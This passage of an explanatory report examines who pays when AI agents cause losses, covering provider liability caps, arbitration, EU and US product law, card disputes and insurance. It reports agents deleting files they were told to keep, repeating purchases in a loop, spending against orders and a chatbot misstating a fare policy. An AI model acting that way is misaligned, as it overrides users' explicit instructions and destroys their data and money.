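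Business customers in Britain are in a slightly better position. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI* explains that a 1982 Act adds an implied promise of reasonable care and skill to contracts for services. A supplier that develops its agent carefully keeps that promise even if the agent makes mistakes. Contracts often replace the implied promise with one to follow good industry practice, which the article suggests might include testing before release, starting with tightly restricted agents, logging incidents and documenting known limitations.

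So the architects couldn't win under either promise just by showing that the agent had ignored a prohibition. They would have a good case if the provider had known that its agent often deleted protected files and had neither restricted it nor told customers. The evidence for that is in the provider's records, and the architects might have to start a claim to see it.

### A $50,000 loss and a year's fees

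Even a user who proves a breach may recover very little, because most terms cap the provider's liability. Anthropic's consumer terms cap it at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous six months. OpenAI's consumer clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, caps it at twelve months' payments or $100 and excludes liability for lost data. For OpenAI's business customers, a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives a limit of twelve months' payments. If the architects' contract had the same limit, they could recover at most $6,000.

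| Terms | Fee in this example | Most the user could recover | Share of a $50,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | $20 a month | $120 | 0.24% |
| OpenAI, consumer | $20 a month | $240 | 0.48% |
| A business contract capped at a year's fees | $500 a month | $6,000 | 12% |

To recover the full $50,000 under a cap of one year's fees, the practice would have to be paying nearly $4,200 a month. The cap is also lower for newer customers, who have had the least time to learn how the agent behaves. A customer who suffers a loss in the second month has paid only two months' fees and can recover no more than that.

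These amounts are caps, and the provider may owe less or nothing. Anthropic's consumer terms exclude liability for damages of any kind, even foreseeable ones, as far as the law allows. The cap matters mainly if a court refuses to enforce that exclusion. Both also protect Anthropic's "Providers", which include its licensors and service providers, so a user who sues a supplier instead may still face them.

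The consumer terms also include an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If someone else sues Anthropic over something Claude did for a user, Anthropic can ask the user to pay, including its lawyers' fees, with no cap on the amount. National Law Review describes a similar indemnity in Meta's terms for businesses that use its AI agents. A shop whose agent misstates a refund policy could therefore face one claim from the customer and another from Meta.

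Suing for $120 or even $6,000 rarely makes sense if it requires a lawyer. OpenAI's consumer and business terms send disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces court. ConductAtlas reports that American users of Claude also give up the right to join a class action, in which many people with small claims could share the cost of one case. They can opt out of arbitration by email within 30 days of opening an account, but most won't have a complaint by then.

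### When a court can set the terms aside

American courts generally enforce limits on liability between businesses, but many states won't let a company limit its liability for fraud or deliberate harm. Some also apply this rule to gross negligence, an extreme failure to take care. In Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), an agent told to buy ten chairs at $100 each gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The law firm expects the customer to argue that this was gross negligence in order to recover more than the liability limit.

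A large mistake wouldn't prove the argument, because a loop that costs $100,000 could result from a fault that careful testing missed. The argument would be much stronger against a provider that knew about the loop and released the agent without any spending limit. The architects would need similar evidence that the provider had known about deletions and done nothing. They would look for something like the admission of "a critical bug" that Jer Crane attributes to Cursor's staff.

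A customer who can't recover more than the cap allows may still be able to leave the contract. Mayer Brown suggests that a business tied to a three-year contract could try to end it early if the agent regularly fails at its main job. A business could also complain that an update made the agent worse, even if the contract doesn't mention updates, because American law implies a duty of good faith into contracts. Either claim could save the business two years of fees, though it wouldn't restore a lost archive.

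Consumers in Europe have much stronger protection. A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services requires a product to have the qualities that consumers can reasonably expect, given the company's advertising. The company can depart from this standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific shortcoming and the consumer accepts it expressly and separately. "AI can make mistakes" in the small print is unlikely to meet that test. Requiring customers to tick a box stating that the agent sometimes deletes files it was told to keep might meet it, but would also reduce sales.

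The directive entitles the consumer to get a working product, pay a lower price or end the contract, and leaves damages largely to national law. Courts can also refuse to enforce a standard term, including a liability cap, that unfairly disadvantages a consumer. One British rule fits deleted files especially well. If digital content a consumer has bought damages their other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented it, the seller has to repair the damage or pay for it.

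The companies already allow for these differences. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) refer residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK to separate terms, and Anthropic has also published separate terms for them. The architects wouldn't benefit, because they aren't consumers. In Britain they could still argue that a liability cap in the provider's standard terms was unreasonable. A court would then consider, among other things, whether the provider could have afforded to pay and could have insured itself.

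### When a product counts as defective

A user who can't win under the contract may be able to claim that the agent was a defective product. The EU's Directive 2024/2853, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof that they were careless. The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's computer or on the company's servers. A contract can't exclude or cap this liability. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, so a user might claim against the model developer as well as the agent provider.

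A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts ask what the public at large may expect, and consider how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it and how any continued learning affects it. According to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A provider therefore can't avoid liability just by warning customers that its agent may do anything.

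The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be very hard for someone who can see only the chat window. The directive makes this easier. Once the claim looks plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, showing that a defect was likely can be enough.

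But the directive covers few of the losses in this report. Only individuals can claim, so companies such as PocketOS can't. The directive covers injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but excludes any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also used it privately. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money an agent spent against orders. If the wedding photographer's agent had deleted her family's holiday pictures, she could claim for them, but she couldn't claim for her clients' pictures or for a spreadsheet she used for both household and business accounts.

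Even for private data, compensation may be small. A user who can restore the pictures from a backup at no cost has lost nothing the directive compensates. If the user kept no backup, a court can reduce the award because the user was at fault. If the pictures mean a great deal to their owner but have almost no market value, it is uncertain what a court would award beyond the cost of trying to recover them.

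The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software or data. If an agent changes every few weeks, a court may have to decide whether an update was substantial enough to make it a new product. Each member state has to write the new directive into its own law. If a state is late, a user generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, and can only ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

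### Is disobeying a plain instruction a defect?

The photographer could argue that the provider presented its agent as something people direct in plain English, so the public may expect "do not delete any photographs" to work. The provider could reply that everyone knows language models are unpredictable, and that one bad run in several thousand doesn't make the product defective. Both arguments are about what people may expect from the product in general, regardless of what happened in her run.

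The EU's highest court took a similar approach to pacemakers in 2015. It held that if a batch had an abnormally high risk of failure, every pacemaker in it could count as defective, and a patient didn't have to show that their own had a fault. An agent provider's customers all use much the same product, so failure rates from other people's sessions could be the photographer's best evidence. The comparison is limited because the court stressed that pacemaker patients are especially vulnerable, and people can reasonably expect less from software that sorts pictures.

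It seems best to treat an agent's disobedience as evidence of a defect, and to judge the strength of that evidence by the circumstances. The evidence is strong if the instruction was clear and in the model's context, the harm was serious, and the provider could have prevented it cheaply, for instance by keeping deleted files for a month. It is weak if the agent merely used the wrong format for a report, which is also disobedience but has nothing to do with safety.

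If the agent's software dropped her prohibition when it summarised a long conversation, the photographer has an even simpler argument against the provider, because a careful engineer can find and fix that fault without making the model more obedient. No court appears to have decided a case like hers, and the first decisions may depend on details such as whether the provider offered a setting that protected files and how visible that setting was.

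### Why American product law helps less

American law also makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but mainly when the product injures someone or damages other property. If the buyer has only lost money, courts in most states apply the economic loss rule and limit the buyer to claims under the contract. In a 1986 case about ships' turbines that had damaged only themselves, the US Supreme Court reasoned that the law didn't need to give the buyer protection it hadn't paid for, because the buyer could have bargained for a better warranty or insured against the loss.

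That reasoning assumes a buyer who can bargain. It suits a shipping company much better than someone who clicks "I agree" to a $20 subscription, but courts often apply the rule to both. The architects would argue that the agent destroyed other property, since their archive was separate from the agent. Whether deleted data counts as property for this purpose is unsettled, and a provider would say that the $50,000 is a business expense.

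Dickinson Wright notes that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products. It cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. A mother sued after her teenage son's death, so the economic loss rule wasn't an obstacle. The decision makes it easier to argue that an agent is a product, but it does little to help a user who has lost only files or money.

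### When the advertising was untrue

A false claim in an advertisement can help a user get around a disclaimer if the claim was specific enough. American courts tend to dismiss vague praise as sales talk that no reasonable buyer relies on, and Replit's "the safest place for vibe coding" might be dismissed this way. Cursor's description of its "Destructive Guardrails" is a claim about what the product does, which a user could check against the logs.

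National Law Review describes a growing gap between sales presentations that emphasise intelligence and automation and contracts that disclaim responsibility when those features fail. A customer can argue that the sales claims induced it to sign, but would have to show that they were false and that it relied on them. To recover for fraud, it would also have to show that the seller knew the claims were false or didn't care whether they were true. Many business contracts include a clause stating that the customer relied on nothing outside the contract, so a customer is better protected if the agreement includes any sales promise that matters to it.

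A company that misleads its customers can still be liable even if it gives the correct information elsewhere. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) points out that Air Canada had the correct fare policy on another page of its website, and the tribunal still held it responsible for what the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt. A user could make the same argument if an advertisement promises that an agent will always ask before deleting, but the terms warn that it may not.

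Florida's attorney general has also asked a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe, accurate or reliable, according to Dickinson Wright. Such an order would protect future customers but wouldn't compensate anyone for lost files. Many American states let consumers themselves sue over deceptive practices, and some award extra damages or lawyers' fees, which can make a small claim worth bringing.

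### Purchases made against orders

The customer in Mayer Brown's example wanted ten chairs for $1,000 and now has charges of $100,000. It may first think of telling the bank that the payments were unauthorised. American federal law generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use counts as unauthorised only if it is by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit from it.

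The customer's claim will probably fail whether a court treats the agent as a tool or as something more like a person. In the first case, the customer placed the orders. In the second, the customer gave the agent the card, and the seller had reason to think the orders were genuine. The customer also has the chairs. The result might differ if the agent had used a card that nobody gave it, say by finding the number in an old email. Someone who sees the agent as a person would say it had no authority to use that card, but the owner could still be said to have paid if the agent is seen as a tool.

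For debit cards and bank transfers, an American consumer who gives someone a card or password is usually responsible for that person's payments until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Although the rule wasn't written for software, a user who blocks the card as soon as they discover that an agent is acting against instructions will find any later payments much easier to dispute.

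Cardholders can also dispute a charge if the goods never arrived or weren't what they ordered, but that doesn't help when the seller delivered exactly what the agent ordered. If the seller charged one order twice, the bank should correct it, but 1,000 separate orders for one chair look to the bank like 1,000 valid charges. The customer will probably do better by asking the seller to cancel any orders it hasn't shipped, since most sellers would rather do that than process hundreds of returns.

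In the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. For many online payments, the payer has to approve the amount and the recipient, usually in the bank's app. A user who approved a $400 payment this way has authorised it, even if the agent had a $100 limit. If the agent paid with saved details and the user gave no such approval, the user has a better argument that the payment was unauthorised, but the bank will ask whether its terms treated using those details as consent.

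A better record of what the user allowed would make these disputes easier to resolve. In September 2025, Google published a protocol for agent payments that attaches a signed record of the user's instructions to a purchase. If the limit was $100 and the charge is $400, the bank and the seller can both see the mismatch. The law or card company rules would still have to determine who bears the loss.

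### What users get in practice

Most users who recover their data will get it from a backup, and most who receive money will get it because the provider chooses to pay. Replit offered Lemkin a refund and Railway restored PocketOS's database, both without a court order. Acting quickly matters more at first than legal arguments, because a system may overwrite deleted data within a few days. The user should stop the agent, contact the company that hosts the data, and save the full conversation and logs, which will be the main evidence in any later claim.

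Refunds are usually discretionary. Anthropic's consumer terms make payments non-refundable unless the terms or the law provide otherwise, and the summary of OpenAI's business terms describes a similar default. A provider that returns a month's fee may ask the customer to give up further claims in exchange. Before the architects accept $500 on that condition, they should find out whether they could recover the $6,000.

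Insurance is more promising for businesses, but the type of policy matters. General liability insurance covers claims by other people, so it wouldn't pay the architects for the loss of their own archive. Property insurance often excludes electronic data or covers it only up to a small amount. Cyber insurance commonly pays to restore data after an attack, but the architects weren't attacked, so they would need a policy that also covers accidental system failures. Even then, the insurer might argue that the system didn't fail, because the agent used valid access to delete the files.

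Insurers have also begun to exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, produced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. These exclusions affect claims by third parties more than a user's own losses. But an insurer can add a similar exclusion to other policies, and a business may not notice it at renewal. A business that gives agents access to important data should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers data deleted by the business's own software.

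A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover legal claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This gives the insurer a baseline to measure against, but it excludes failures that continue at the rate found in the assessment. If an agent broke one instruction in 1,000 when Armilla assessed it and still does, its performance hasn't worsened, so the policyholder might receive nothing.

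### Are the disclaimers fair?

Providers have a serious argument for limiting their liability, because they don't know how much each customer stands to lose and so can't charge more when the risk is greater. One customer paying $20 a month may use the agent to rename holiday pictures, while another paying the same price has connected it to the only copy of a company's accounts. The second customer knows what is at stake and can keep a backup.

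Suppose, for illustration, that an agent wrongly deletes the data of one customer in 2,000 each year, and that the loss is $500 in 99% of cases and $1 million in the other 1%. Covering every loss in full would cost the provider about $5.25 per customer per year, of which $5 would go to the million-dollar losses. If the provider passed this cost on equally, customers with only holiday photos to lose would be paying to insure companies that hadn't made backups.

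But the same numbers are also an argument against excluding almost all liability. Covering each loss up to $5,000 would cost the provider about 27 cents per customer per year. That would fully compensate 99% of the people who lost data and leave businesses with unusual risks to buy their own insurance. A provider that says it can't afford this either is much less reliable than assumed here or hasn't calculated the cost.

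A provider could object that one failure can affect many customers at once. If a bad update made the agent delete files for 100,000 customers in one night, even $500 each would come to $50 million. That risk justifies capping what the provider pays for a single event, but not refusing to compensate a customer whose files are deleted in an isolated failure. Customers might also keep fewer backups if they knew the provider would pay, so the provider could reasonably require them to keep a backup or to bear the first part of the loss.

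Agent providers that buy their models from another company have a further argument for limiting what they promise customers. According to Mondaq's *Agentic AI Supply Risk*, they can't negotiate the model developer's terms, can't test every result and may learn of a change to the model only when everybody else does. If they promised customers more than the developer promised them, they would be liable for the difference.

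According to the article, a provider still controls what its agents are permitted to do, how it protects the customer's data and what records the agents leave, so it can make promises about those things whatever the model does. Cloud software companies once made the same complaint about the firms that hosted them, and eventually dealt with it through redundancy, insurance and pricing. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, likewise notes that an agent provider can accept limited duties to its customers even when the model developer accepts none.

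The strongest reason for providers to bear more of the loss is that only they and the model developers can measure the failure rate across all users and lower it. A customer can only reduce the damage from a deletion. Mondaq's *AI Vendor Liability After Mobley v. Workday* advises companies to ask whether the party that controls a risk also bears it. If liability is capped at $120, a provider that halves its deletions saves its customers a great deal of money but gains almost nothing itself, apart from keeping customers it might otherwise have lost.

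A business with some bargaining power can ask the provider for a narrower promise than perfect obedience. Mayer Brown's *Contracting Opportunities And Challenges For Emerging Agentic AI Companies* (2026) recommends a contract schedule listing what the agent may do, which systems it may access and when a person must approve an action. The firm is advising providers, who can use the schedule to limit what they are responsible for, but it would also have helped the architects. If the schedule had barred the agent from deleting anything in the archive, the deletion would have broken the provider's own promise, and the practice could have negotiated a higher liability cap for that breach. Customers on a $20 plan can't negotiate any of this, so they depend on consumer law and their own backups.
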